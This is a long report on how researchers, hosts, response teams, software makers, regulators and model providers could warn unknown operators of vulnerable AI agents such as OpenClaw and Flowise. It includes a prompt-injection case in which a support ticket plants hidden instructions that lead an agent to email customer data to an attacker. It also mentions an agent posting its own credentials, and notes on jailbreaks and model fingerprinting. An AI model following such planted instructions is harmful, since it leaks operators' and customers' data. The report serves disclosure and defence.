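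Many warnings reached an intermediary but went no further. The five largest hosts, which were responsible for 2,082 websites, opened none of the reports. Of the 20 national and regional response teams, 18 acknowledged the message, but ten of those 18 opened no reports either. Stock and colleagues think these ten teams forwarded nothing, because some website owners would probably have clicked on the links if a team had passed them on unopened. These failures are the main reason for caution about Hunt.io's figures. If three companies host most of the exposed agents and none of them forwards the warnings, most operators won't receive them.

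A 2018 study by Stock and colleagues covered more than 24,000 websites, and in its main experiment they emailed the sites' contacts directly. Some sites ran old versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. Others had accidentally published a Git folder, which can contain the site's source code and passwords. Among owners who opened the report, more than 70 per cent of those with an exposed Git folder fixed it, compared with about a third of those running old versions of WordPress. The researchers suggest that Git users tend to have more technical knowledge.

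An exposed OpenClaw panel is more like the Git folder, since in both cases someone who can run a server has misconfigured it. An outdated copy of OpenClaw is more like an outdated copy of WordPress.

They also tried to reach 364 websites that had not responded to the first emails, using letters, phone calls, web forms, social media and addresses they had looked up by hand. This took about 60 hours, including looking for contacts. The owners of 38 sites opened the report, and 19 of them fixed the flaw.

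A more recent experiment, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), warned people whose websites were hosting malicious PDF files. The table compares the results with those of the groups that were not warned.

| Study | Problem | Who received the warning | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Old WordPress | Hosts | 25.8% | 23.3% |
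| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Old WordPress | Response teams and similar bodies | 25.9% | 23.3% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Flaw specific to one site | Hosts | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Flaw specific to one site | Response teams and similar bodies | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Exposed Git folder | Website contacts | About 24% | 13% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Old WordPress | Website contacts | About 17% | 14% |
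| *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* | Malicious PDF files | Website contacts | 29.6% | 6.1% |

The last column matters because many sites recover without help. WordPress can update itself, and some owners replace or close their sites. OpenClaw operators often try the software and then switch it off, so a drop in exposed agents a month after a warning may be weak evidence that the warning worked.

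The PDF study had the largest difference between the warned and unwarned groups. This fits what hosts told Stivala and colleagues, since the files were already doing harm and somebody only had to delete them.

Other recent results vary widely. *Are You Sure You Want To Do Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2024) describes an attempt to warn the operators of 15,820 vulnerable IoT backends. According to Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, operators fixed only 2.25 per cent of them. These backends may be the closest match to self-run agents, because many had faulty settings and the researchers had to find the operators through network records.

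*Effective Notification Campaigns* (Maass, 2021) describes an experiment with 2,738 letters, 1,403 emails and a control group of 606. The warnings concerned a privacy setting that could put website owners in breach of data protection law. Owners fixed 76.3 per cent of sites after letters from law researchers that presented the problem as a legal one, and 33.9 per cent after emails from computer scientists. A finder can't post a letter to an unknown operator, but a host that has the operator's billing address could.

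### How many of 10,000 agents would be repaired?

Suppose a finder discovers 10,000 exposed agents running outdated software and asks the hosts to warn the operators. The 2016 WordPress result gives a rough estimate of the outcome, because those warnings also went through hosts and the repair was also a software update.

With a warning, operators would repair 2,580 of the agents (25.8 per cent) in about a month, compared with 2,330 (23.3 per cent) without one. The warning would therefore lead to about 250 more repairs, and 7,420 agents would still be vulnerable.

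The estimate depends heavily on the choice of study. The 2018 figures for exposed Git folders imply that a warning would lead to about 1,100 extra repairs. That estimate may be more accurate for agents with badly configured panels, but the 2018 researchers wrote to the websites' own contacts, which many agents don't have.

It is also unclear whether agent operators behave like website owners. They might respond faster, since an attacker who takes over an agent may be able to read their email and spend money on their account with a model provider. But many are new to running a server, and some have forgotten that the agent is still on. The website studies also concerned flaws that had a definite fix. An operator warned about prompt injection may have no update to install and may need to remove some of the agent's access, which makes it less useful.

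### Organisations that warn strangers for a living

Some organisations send these warnings routinely and have built the trust that an unknown researcher lacks. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure is a group of volunteers who look for vulnerable systems on the internet and tell the people responsible. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos say the institute has published guidance on notification based on its own campaigns, aimed at reaching staff who handle incidents and abuse.

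The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit founded in 2004, sends free reports to network owners, internet providers and national response teams that sign up for them. Anyone can receive reports about their own domain or IP address by proving that they control it. Researchers can also ask Shadowserver to send out their findings. A warning sent this way could reach a company that runs agents on its own network. It wouldn't reach a hobbyist who rents a server and has never heard of Shadowserver, unless the hosting company receives the report and forwards it.

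National response teams have official standing and contacts in their own countries, but they differ widely in what they do with a warning. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a campaign to fix a flaw in name servers, the machines that translate domain names into IP addresses. The researchers wrote to 168 national teams and linked to a website where each could compare its country's progress with others'. About 2 per cent of the teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate. Over three rounds of warnings, operators fixed 53.59 per cent of the vulnerable name servers, far better than most other results here. The campaign took many months, however, so some of those servers would have disappeared or been fixed anyway.

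A response team can do more when it already knows who owns which addresses. The Dutch municipalities in the study by Angelova and colleagues had given their addresses to the team that serves local government, so it could warn them without relying on WHOIS. Hardly anyone running a personal agent has such a team to register with.

### CISA's power to ask for a name

The United States has gone further and given its cybersecurity agency, CISA, a way to identify unknown owners. The defence authorisation act for 2021 lets CISA subpoena internet providers for basic customer details, such as a name, address and telephone number. CISA must first have found a specific vulnerability in a system connected to the internet, have reason to believe that it relates to critical infrastructure, and be unable to identify the owner. Within seven days of receiving the details, CISA must tell the owner about the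 vulnerability and the subpoena, but the owner doesn't have to accept any help.

The law covers systems commonly used for industrial, commercial, scientific or governmental work related to critical infrastructure. It excludes personal devices, including phones, home computers and home routers. An agent that helps run a water company's pumps might qualify, but a hobbyist's coding agent would not.

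Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, so CISA would need at least 500 subpoenas for 10,000 agents, even if they all qualified. Subpoenas would also have little practical use for agents on servers in China, where Hunt.io located about a quarter of the addresses in its sample. And the law is about devices, so if a finder has only a GitHub account name, CISA has no vulnerable machine to ask an internet provider about.

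### Have any of them sent warnings about AI agents?

Shadowserver has, through its daily reports on exposed AI hacking tools. The same reports could list exposed personal assistants if Shadowserver scanned for them.

Most other public warnings have been general advice to anyone who might be running an agent. On 4 February 2026, the University of Toronto's security team advised readers to update OpenClaw to version 2026.1.29 or later, and to replace their tokens and credentials if they had visited untrusted sites while running an older version. It is harder to know how many operators have received private warnings, because response teams and hosts rarely publish them.

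A public notice can reach people nobody can identify, because they recognise the software they use. This works for a flaw in OpenClaw that thousands of people share and the developers have already patched. The researcher dealing with the pseudonymous coding agent can't use a notice in the same way, because the credentials the agent posted belong to a single operator, and publishing a notice would show everyone else where to find those credentials.

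## Can the makers of agent software reach operators they do not know?

The maker of an agent's software has an advantage over hosts and response teams because its program is already running on the operator's machine. If the maker can send a fix or a message to the program, it doesn't need to know the operator's name. But people who install agent software themselves can copy it, change it or go months without updating it, and then the maker may no longer be able to reach them.

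### How a maker reaches people it can't name

Makers usually start with a security advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and identifies the first safe version. Public databases copy the advisory, and scanning programs compare the databases with the packages on a machine. This works for a company that runs a scanner, but a hobbyist who set up an agent on a rented server probably doesn't have one and has to learn about the flaw some other way.

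The program can also check for a newer version and display a warning in its control panel, but many operators talk to their agent through a messaging app and seldom open the panel. A warning in the chat would reach them, though it might look like any other message from the agent.

Automatic updates don't require the operator to read anything, but some operators switch them off because an update can break something that works. Others run the software in a container, a package holding the program and everything it needs to run. A container stays at the same version until somebody replaces it. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a set of third-party notes on OpenClaw's security, tells these operators to download the new container and restart it by hand.

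Finally, a maker can withdraw a bad version. On npm, the public registry that distributes OpenClaw, the maker can mark a version as deprecated, so that anyone installing it sees a warning, and can sometimes remove it. Both measures protect new users, but they don't reach the operator of an agent that has been running since January, because that agent doesn't need to contact npm again.

All these methods tend to miss forks, which are separate copies of a project's code that other people maintain. A fork may have a different package name that scanners don't recognise, and its update checks may go to the fork's maintainer or nowhere. The official update may also erase changes that operators have made to their own copy, so they have to work the repair into their version themselves.

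### OpenClaw: a quick patch and slow updates

OpenClaw's developers fixed CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that let a malicious web page steal the control panel's token, in about two days. An automated testing tool built by the security firm Ethiack found it on 26 January 2026, in a copy of OpenClaw the firm had set up for testing. Ethiack reported the flaw that evening and wrote a fix at the developers' request. The fix was in the project's main code by the evening of 28 January, according to *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026).

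Most operators had to wait for a numbered release. Version 2026.1.29 came out on 30 January according to The Hacker News (2026), or on 29 January according to Techzine. Ethiack's post, dated 29 January, links to complete code for the attack, so attackers may have had it before most operators could install the release.

The formal notices came later. The CVE record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, dates from 1 February, and GitHub added the maker's advisory to its database late on 2 February. Until then, a scanner relying on those records could not have flagged the flaw. Meanwhile, a second security firm, depthfirst, had independently found the same flaw and published *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). An attacker might also have found it, given that two firms did so within days of each other.

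Operators who looked for advice found conflicting accounts. The maker's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), lists every version up to 2026.1.28 as affected, while depthfirst lists versions only up to 2026.1.24-1. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* described a different flaw under the same CVE number, one that let anyone who could reach the panel download the operator's stored keys. An operator who believed this might have closed the panel to the internet and considered the problem solved, but closing it didn't stop the real attack.

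The project's name changes also made it harder for operators to tell whether the advisory applied to them. The advisory lists one affected package, clawdbot, but the update instructions in the third-party notes install a package called openclaw. Operators had to know that these were the same program, and even Hunt.io's researchers mistook the older names for forks.

Some operators may also have thought they were already safe, because OpenClaw can ask for permission before it runs a dangerous command and can confine commands to a container. Mav Levin, the depthfirst researcher credited with the discovery, told The Hacker News that these defences were meant to restrain a misbehaving model. An attacker with the stolen token could switch them off.

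The names on the control panels give a rough idea of how many copies stayed vulnerable because, according to the third-party notes, versions named "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" predate the patch. On 3 February, 91.2 per cent of the 17,470 panels whose titles Hunt.io had read still showed one of those names. In SecurityScorecard's scan, published six days later, the share was 78 per cent. According to the same notes, some panels with the new name may be out of date too.

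The two firms scanned differently and new users were installing the latest version, so the fall from 91 to 78 per cent doesn't measure the rate of repair. The 78 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the 32 per cent of instances that SecurityScorecard judged open to remote code execution. The scan is therefore consistent with anywhere from about a third to about four fifths of instances being vulnerable.

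Nobody has a comparable figure for copies on private machines, where depthfirst says most people run OpenClaw. The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026) repeats an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 users by the security firm OX Security, which based it on download counts. The true number may be much lower, because one person can download a program several times. The scans still probably missed most of the people who needed the update.

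Attackers look for operators who have not updated their software. Pillar Security recorded attackers trying to connect to OpenClaw using an old version of its communication protocol, so they could exploit login weaknesses that the developers had already fixed.

### Flowise: months to update

OpenClaw's operators had only days to react before researchers counted them. Operators of Flowise, an open-source program for building AI agents, had about seven months between the patch and the first known attacks.

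Researcher Kim SooHyun reported the flaw, CVE-2025-59528, and Flowise fixed it in version 3.0.6 in September 2025, according to SC Media's *Active exploitation of max severity Flowise bug threatens broad compromise*. In older versions, an attacker with an API token, a key that programs use to connect to the server, could run their own code and take over the whole machine.

In April 2026, the security firm VulnCheck detected the first attacks. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that they seemed to come from a single Starlink address, so there was little sign yet of a broad campaign. VulnCheck also saw between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise instances exposed to the internet.

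SecurityWeek cautions that it is unclear how many of those instances were running a vulnerable version. The count would still include a server whose operator installed 3.0.6 on the day it was released. The evidence therefore does not support SC Media's statement that more than 12,000 instances could be compromised.

Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's vice president of security research, told SecurityWeek that defenders had had time to patch. This is a fair criticism of the large corporations that Condon says use Flowise, but extra months don't help an operator who never learns that a patch exists.

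Better measurements are possible, at least for OpenClaw. Hunt.io found that each release of OpenClaw's control panel loads files with distinctive names, so anyone who opens the page can tell which version is running. Weekly scans of those names could show how quickly operators update after an advisory. The developers could then compare how quickly operators respond to a notice on the project's page and to a warning inside the program.

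### A tool server that nobody maintained

OpenClaw and Flowise at least received patches, but a small program published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did not. The program demonstrated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, by letting an agent read and write an SQLite database. Anthropic labelled it as an example not meant for live use.

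Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an SQL injection flaw in an MCP server. The server pasted users' text directly into its database commands, so an attacker could write text that the database would treat as a command. In Trend Micro's example, a customer submits a support ticket containing such text, which plants a second ticket with hidden instructions for the company's AI agent. When the agent works through the open tickets, it follows those instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

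Anthropic archived the code on 29 May 2025, leaving it readable but closed to changes. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the flaw was out of scope because the program was an archived demonstration, and planned no patch. By then, people had forked or copied the code more than 5,000 times.

Trend Micro infers that the flaw is in thousands of agents, many of them probably in live use. The number of forks is weak evidence for this. Programmers often fork a project just to read it or try it out, and a fork on GitHub does not show whether the code is running anywhere. The number of forks can also understate the number of agents, because someone can download the code without forking it, and one fork may supply many agents.

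It is reasonable for a company not to maintain sample code forever, and even if Anthropic had patched this code, each fork's owner would still have had to copy the fix over. Trend Micro published an article with instructions that any owner could follow to correct the code. But owners had to find the article first, and nobody had a list of the people running the program.

### Forced updates and remote shut-off

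A maker could avoid most of these problems by taking the decision away from operators. Its software could install security updates whether or not they agreed, or stop working when the maker sent a signal. This would reach agents whose operators nobody can identify, including operators who have forgotten that their agent is still running.

Many people run their own agent because they don't want a company to have that kind of control. OpenClaw's creator advertised it with the words "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." An unexpected update can also change how an agent behaves or break its connection to another service. A shut-off is more disruptive, since it may stop the agent partway through moving files or answering customers.

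The more serious objection is that an attacker who seized the update channel could reach the same people, and if every copy updated itself at once, a bad release would reach all of them before anyone noticed. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* warned that one compromised developer account could put a backdoor into hundreds of thousands of copies of OpenClaw. This has happened on a smaller scale to other agent software. OpenClaw Hub's *CVE-2026-25253 Explained* lists a February 2026 supply-chain attack involving a malicious npm release, version 2.3.0, of the command-line program for the coding agent Cline.

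Makers can reduce the risk by requiring two people to sign each release with separate keys, and by sending it to a few machines before the rest, though this staged release delays urgent repairs. Operators can still delete the update code, which is easy in open-source software. Forced updates would therefore work better on careless operators than on those who are hiding on purpose.

Automatic security updates that operators can switch off seem the better compromise. They would still reach most careless operators, because people who never look at their settings keep the default. A remote shut-off is harder to justify while a patch exists. It might be worth having for a flaw like prompt injection, which may have no complete patch, but the maker would then have to decide, without knowing anything about what an agent is doing, when it had become too dangerous to run.

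Makers can protect some operators without a remote channel by building checks into the software. According to the third-party notes, newer versions of OpenClaw won't start if the control panel is open to other machines and the operator hasn't set a token or password. The check runs on the operator's computer, so an attacker has no signal to forge. It protects only operators who have installed one of these versions.

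None of these tools is much help in reaching the operator of the pseudonymous coding agent that posted its own credentials. An update goes to every copy of a version, and the maker can't tell which copy belongs to that account. The maker could put a message in every control panel asking whoever runs the account to get in touch, but attackers use the software too, so the message could alert them just as a public appeal could.

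### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) legally requires some makers to tell users. It applies to hardware and software products that businesses supply on the EU market. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, although most of the Act's rules start on 11 December 2027.

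A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product now has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. According to Freshfields, it must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and what they can do about it. OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist* quotes wording that allows a national response team to tell users if the manufacturer is slow to do so. The Act's fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

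Addleshaw Goddard notes that these duties also cover older products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. But they apply only once someone is exploiting the vulnerability or after a severe security incident, so a finder's report of an unexploited flaw doesn't trigger them. If Flowise counts as a commercial product, the attacks on it probably would have triggered the duties had they come after September.

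The Act also doesn't give manufacturers their users' addresses. The Linux Foundation's *Step 3*, a guide for open-source projects, expects most projects to meet the duty by publishing a notice, which won't reach an operator who doesn't read notices. The rules starting in 2027 may help that operator more, because Annex I of the Act calls for automatic security updates, where applicable, that are on by default, with an opt-out.

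Much agent software is free, and the European Commission says that the Cyber Resilience Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on what counts as commercial, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes it as non-binding. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* says that selling the software or a paid edition counts, as does requiring users' personal data for most purposes other than security. A free project might therefore be able to ask for an email address solely to send security warnings without becoming commercial, although many operators would give a false one.

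The Act has a separate category, the open-source steward, for organisations such as foundations that support free software intended for commercial use. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) describes stewards' obligations as limited. They must have a security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well, and must meet some reporting duties. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a compliance guide, gives September 2026 as the start of the reporting duties. That date is open to argument because the duties come from Article 24, most of which applies only from December 2027.

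| Who | Reports to the authorities | Tells users |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells agent software | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Affected users, and sometimes all users |
| An open-source steward | Exploited vulnerabilities, if it helps develop the software, and severe incidents in its development systems | Apparently only about those severe incidents |
| Someone who gives software away outside any business | No duty under the Act | No duty under the Act |
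| Someone who only runs an agent | No duty under the Act | No duty under the Act |

Hobby operators are in the last row because the Act regulates people who make products available to others. Hobbyists don't have to register an agent, install updates or give anyone a contact address.

A company that builds free agent software into a product it sells is a manufacturer of that product and must warn its customers. BCLP explains that if the company finds a flaw in the free component, it should also tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has made. The developers of a project like OpenClaw could include that fix in their next release, but sharing a fix would do little for the SQLite server, whose maintainer has stopped making releases.

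## What can the model provider do, and what does it owe?

An agent can run for months without contacting the maker of its software, but it uses its model every time it decides what to do next. Unless the model runs on the operator's own machine, each decision requires a request to a company where somebody has an account. That company usually has an email address and payment details for the account, so it may be able to warn an operator whom nobody else can identify.

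### What a provider can see

At each step, the agent's software sends the model a prompt containing the operator's instructions and whatever the agent has just read. The model answers with text or with a tool call, a structured request such as "post this comment". The software often carries out the tool call on the operator's machine and puts the result in the next prompt. When the coding agent in the earlier example posted its credentials, the provider's servers would have handled both the hidden instructions and the text of the public reply, but they might never have received the name of the agent's account on the code-hosting site.

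The provider's retention rules determine what it still has a week later. OpenAI keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, but approved customers can choose zero data retention, which leaves almost no content behind. OpenAI has account and billing details either way. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic generally doesn't keep what developers' software sends to its models, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. If its automated systems flag a conversation, it may keep the content for up to two years.

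Many operators buy access through another company. For example, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models from several providers through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does not share customers' prompts or outputs with the model provider. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails the account's address about possible violations and may suspend customers who don't reply. A finder who recognises Claude and writes to Anthropic may therefore have written to a company that can't reach the operator. A finder who knows that the operator uses AWS still can't tell which company to write to, because AWS customers can also use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service for which Anthropic handles the data.

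A model-routing service such as OpenRouter lets operators use models from many providers through one account. OpenRouter records the length and timing of each request, but with a few exceptions it keeps prompts and outputs only if the customer opts in. OpenRouter also says each provider has its own retention policy.

Finally, some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An operator who runs such a model on their own computer sends no data to the developer.

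| How the operator gets the model | Who has the operator's account | Who may have the prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, for up to 30 days by default |
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for 30 days with its most capable models |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| Through OpenRouter | OpenRouter | The provider that ran the model, if its policy allows |
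| Downloaded weights on the operator's own machine | No model provider | Only the operator |

### Finding out which model an agent uses

Before using any of these routes, the finder has to work out which company to contact. Asking the agent is unreliable because its operator can instruct it to name the wrong model. Researchers have developed model fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its behavior.

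*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) describes a way to guess which model an agent runs on using only conversation. A helper model writes a question suited to the agent's job, and the agent answers it. The method then compares the agent with candidate models by giving them the same question, having them continue the agent's answer, and asking follow-up questions. The candidate whose replies are most similar to the agent's is the best guess. With 27 candidates and 18 sets of hidden instructions, the best guess was right 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 48 per cent for an earlier method. The right model was among the top three guesses 90.3 per cent of the time.

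*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses the mistakes that agents make with tools. It tells an agent to pass awkward text to a tool exactly as written, for example an identifier with an invisible character in it. Models split text into units called tokens differently, so some garble the identifier and the tool rejects it. The agent then tries to repair its request, and models also differ in the order of the repairs they try. Llama-3-8B often cut the text short and failed again, while the larger Llama-3-70B more often corrected the formatting.

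With 50 of these tests, the method identified the right model 96 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had told the other models to pose as GPT-4o. With ten tests, it was right 92.8 per cent of the time. But there were only six candidates, all of them old by late 2026, and the method requires seeing the agent's tool calls and error messages, which someone looking at a public account usually can't do. It also works by making the agent malfunction, which is hard to justify on a stranger's live system.

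Website owners can fingerprint visiting agents without asking them anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and timing of agents on 14 models as they looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. They then used a classifier to identify the model from this behaviour. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and mistaken identifications, ranged from 45 per cent for the hardest model to 96 per cent for the easiest. However, a classifier trained on agents with one kind of browser software did little better than chance on agents with another, and the method was poor at spotting models missing from the training data. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses network and browser traces to identify the agent product rather than the model, which could lead a finder to the software's maker.

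For the coding agent, the conversational method fits best, since a finder could put the questions in an issue report. It would probably do worse there than in the laboratory, because a coding agent may ignore questions and its model may not be among the candidates. Even at 80.6 per cent accuracy, the best guess would be the wrong model about one time in five. Unless that model came from the right company anyway, the finder would give details of an unrepaired flaw to a company that has nothing to do with the agent. Even a correct guess may not tell the company enough. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers said they need to know the model's version and how the user got access to it, and these fingerprinting methods don't reveal whether an operator pays Anthropic or AWS.

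Fingerprinting can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Lugoloobi and colleagues present it mainly as a danger, because a hostile website that recognises a model can choose an attack known to work on it. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a method that uses patterns in network traffic to identify which of a known set of agents a person is using. The method was 86.7 per cent accurate and did not involve reading any messages.

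### How a provider could pass on a warning

A finder could make do with a rough guess if the provider checked its own records. A relay for the coding agent might work like this:

1. The finder sends the provider a link to the agent's public reply, the time it appeared, evidence of the flaw and an explanation. The finder doesn't ask who the operator is.
2. The provider confirms that the reply exists, then searches for the same text among the outputs its models produced in the minutes before.
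3. If the text matches one account, the provider emails the account holder and puts a notice on the account page.
4. The provider tells the finder that it has delivered the warning, and nothing else.

Matching the posted text to an account should be easy when the agent has written several distinctive sentences, but a short reply like "Thanks, fixed" could have come from thousands of accounts. The agent's software may also have shortened or reformatted the text before posting it, so the search would have to allow for small differences.

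The account holder may be a business whose customers run their own agents. OpenAI lets businesses tag each request with a safety identifier, a scrambled label that stands for one of their users, and says this makes it possible to trace activity to an individual. The identifier is optional, but if a business uses it, a warning could include it, and the business could look up the user and pass the warning on.

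Even the short answer in the last step tells the finder that the operator is a customer of that provider. The provider could avoid this by sending the same reply whether or not it finds a match, but then the finder wouldn't know whether to keep looking. An honest answer seems worth the small loss of privacy, since the finder had already guessed the model.

### False reports, missing logs and other problems

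Someone might use a relay to harass an operator or get a rival's agent shut down. The search offers some protection because the provider sends nothing unless one of its accounts produced the text. It doesn't stop someone who provokes an agent into posting something odd and then exaggerates the danger, so a report alone should lead to a warning, never a suspension. The provider should also write the warning in its own words. If it forwarded the finder's text and links, an attacker could use the relay to send phishing messages under the provider's name, or a prompt injection to an agent that reads its operator's email.

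The search raises a privacy question because it covers the work of customers who have nothing to do with the report. An automatic search for one passage would show staff very little, but a provider might still have to change its rules to allow it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no employee can read the conversations the company keeps for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log records every access. Anthropic would have to decide whether a stranger's report was a good enough reason.

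A relay would fail more often because of missing logs than because of false reports. Under Anthropic's current rules, a search could find up to 30 days of output from an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2, but would usually find nothing from an agent on an older model. Zero data retention at OpenAI has the same effect. A finder who first writes to the software's maker and waits the two weeks that CERT/CC suggests has used up almost half of the 30 days.

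A provider could keep a hash of each output and delete the text. Anthropic already holds hashes briefly for a feature that compares one request with the next. But changing a single space changes the hash, so the provider would need to hash each sentence separately to have much chance of a match. The provider could also watch new traffic for signs of the same agent. OpenRouter already checks requests for child sexual abuse material as they pass through, including requests from customers with zero data retention, but scanning everyone's traffic to find one careless operator would be much harder to defend.

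Some operators also switch between providers, as MJ Rathbun's did. A single match is still enough, because every account leads to the same person. But the finder may have to send the report to several companies, each of which then knows about an unrepaired flaw. If the operator uses a routing service such as OpenRouter, that service has the operator's account but usually not the text, which the provider behind it may have without knowing whose account it came from. The provider could perhaps find the output, and OpenRouter could then look for a request of the same length at the same time.

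### What providers do now

The documentation that OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS publish on safety checks, data retention and abuse detection doesn't describe a way for outsiders to have a warning passed on to a customer, although a support team might forward one informally. But much of what providers would need to deliver these warnings already exists. When OpenAI's classifiers repeatedly detect high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI emails the customer. If the requests continue, it cuts off the customer's access, usually after seven days.

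OpenAI also monitors some agents for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what people asked for or would accept. It can send an alert to a webhook, an address where the customer's software receives automatic messages. Customers have to set up the webhook themselves, so an operator who has forgotten about an agent probably won't receive the alert. The monitoring also doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces.

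These warnings all start with something the company's own systems detected. To act on a stranger's report, OpenAI would need to add a form for outsiders and a way to search for a match.

### A study of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how willing AI companies are to hear from outsiders. They took 264 vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists and looked for each one's reporting policy in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 policies or security contacts, then classified what the policies said about AI. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. The team also used archived copies to see how policies had changed up to August 2025.

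The study divides the vendors into three groups. The largest consists of 115 "silent" vendors, which accept security reports but have policies that don't mention AI. They may still act on an AI report, as the coding-tool company Cursor did when it patched a prompt injection flaw. Another 103 vendors are "restrictive". Of these, 96 have no reporting channel that the researchers could find, and seven refuse reports about AI.

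The remaining 46 are "proactive", but their policies differ widely. Only nine vendors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, actively encourage reports about AI and explain what they want. Twenty-nine add AI products or flaws to an existing list. The last eight, which included OpenAI at the time, keep AI issues out of their main programme and offer a separate channel without rewards.

Policies also differ on which flaws they accept reports about. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted it, while only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules. These numbers are small, so the proportions could change if a few companies rewrote their policies. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it. A finder will therefore probably do better by describing the consequence, such as leaked credentials, than by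 naming the technique.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling AI applications forward relevant reports to their model provider, or at least say which models they use. That would help when the finder knows the application but not the model. For the pseudonymous coding agent, the warning has to go from the model provider to its customer instead.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept

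OpenAI's rules have changed since the study. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of prompt injection in which an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time. The bounty names only OpenAI's own agents, such as ChatGPT Agent. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for them. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for example, invited selected researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

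The 50 per cent rule means OpenAI doesn't have to investigate attacks that nobody can repeat, but it also excludes some serious ones. If an attack works one time in five and an attacker can leave ten hostile issue reports for a coding agent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.

Google divides attacks on prompts into four categories. According to *FLARE-AI*, Google's AI bounty accepts three of them and sends the fourth, content violations, to other channels. Piao and colleagues found that, as of 2025, Google rejected jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session.

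Anthropic has been more interested in jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote its invitation to send "any reports on model safety concerns" and say it expanded its bug bounty to test its safeguards. They quote no Anthropic rule specifically on prompt injection. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Claude finds in other people's software, while a separate policy covers reports from outside researchers.

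None of these programmes clearly covers a flaw in a customer's agent. *FLARE-AI* compared the three companies' reporting forms and found that each covers only the company's own systems. A finder could report that the model follows hidden instructions too readily, but the leaked credentials and excessive permissions belong to the operator. OpenAI does ask developers to use its disclosure programme to report safety or security issues with "anything else related to OpenAI". That wording is broad enough to make a report worth trying, though it doesn't commit OpenAI to contacting the customer.

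### Who should be responsible?

When a provider runs the agent as well as the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, it is the vendor and the ordinary disclosure process applies. The dispute is about agents that customers build and run themselves.

The argument for giving providers a duty starts with the fact that a provider that sells directly to operators can both contact them and change the model. A hosting company can contact the operator but can't change the model, and the software's maker often can't contact the operator. If a provider makes its hosted model better at resisting hidden instructions, it also protects agents whose operators have forgotten about them, because nobody has to install anything.

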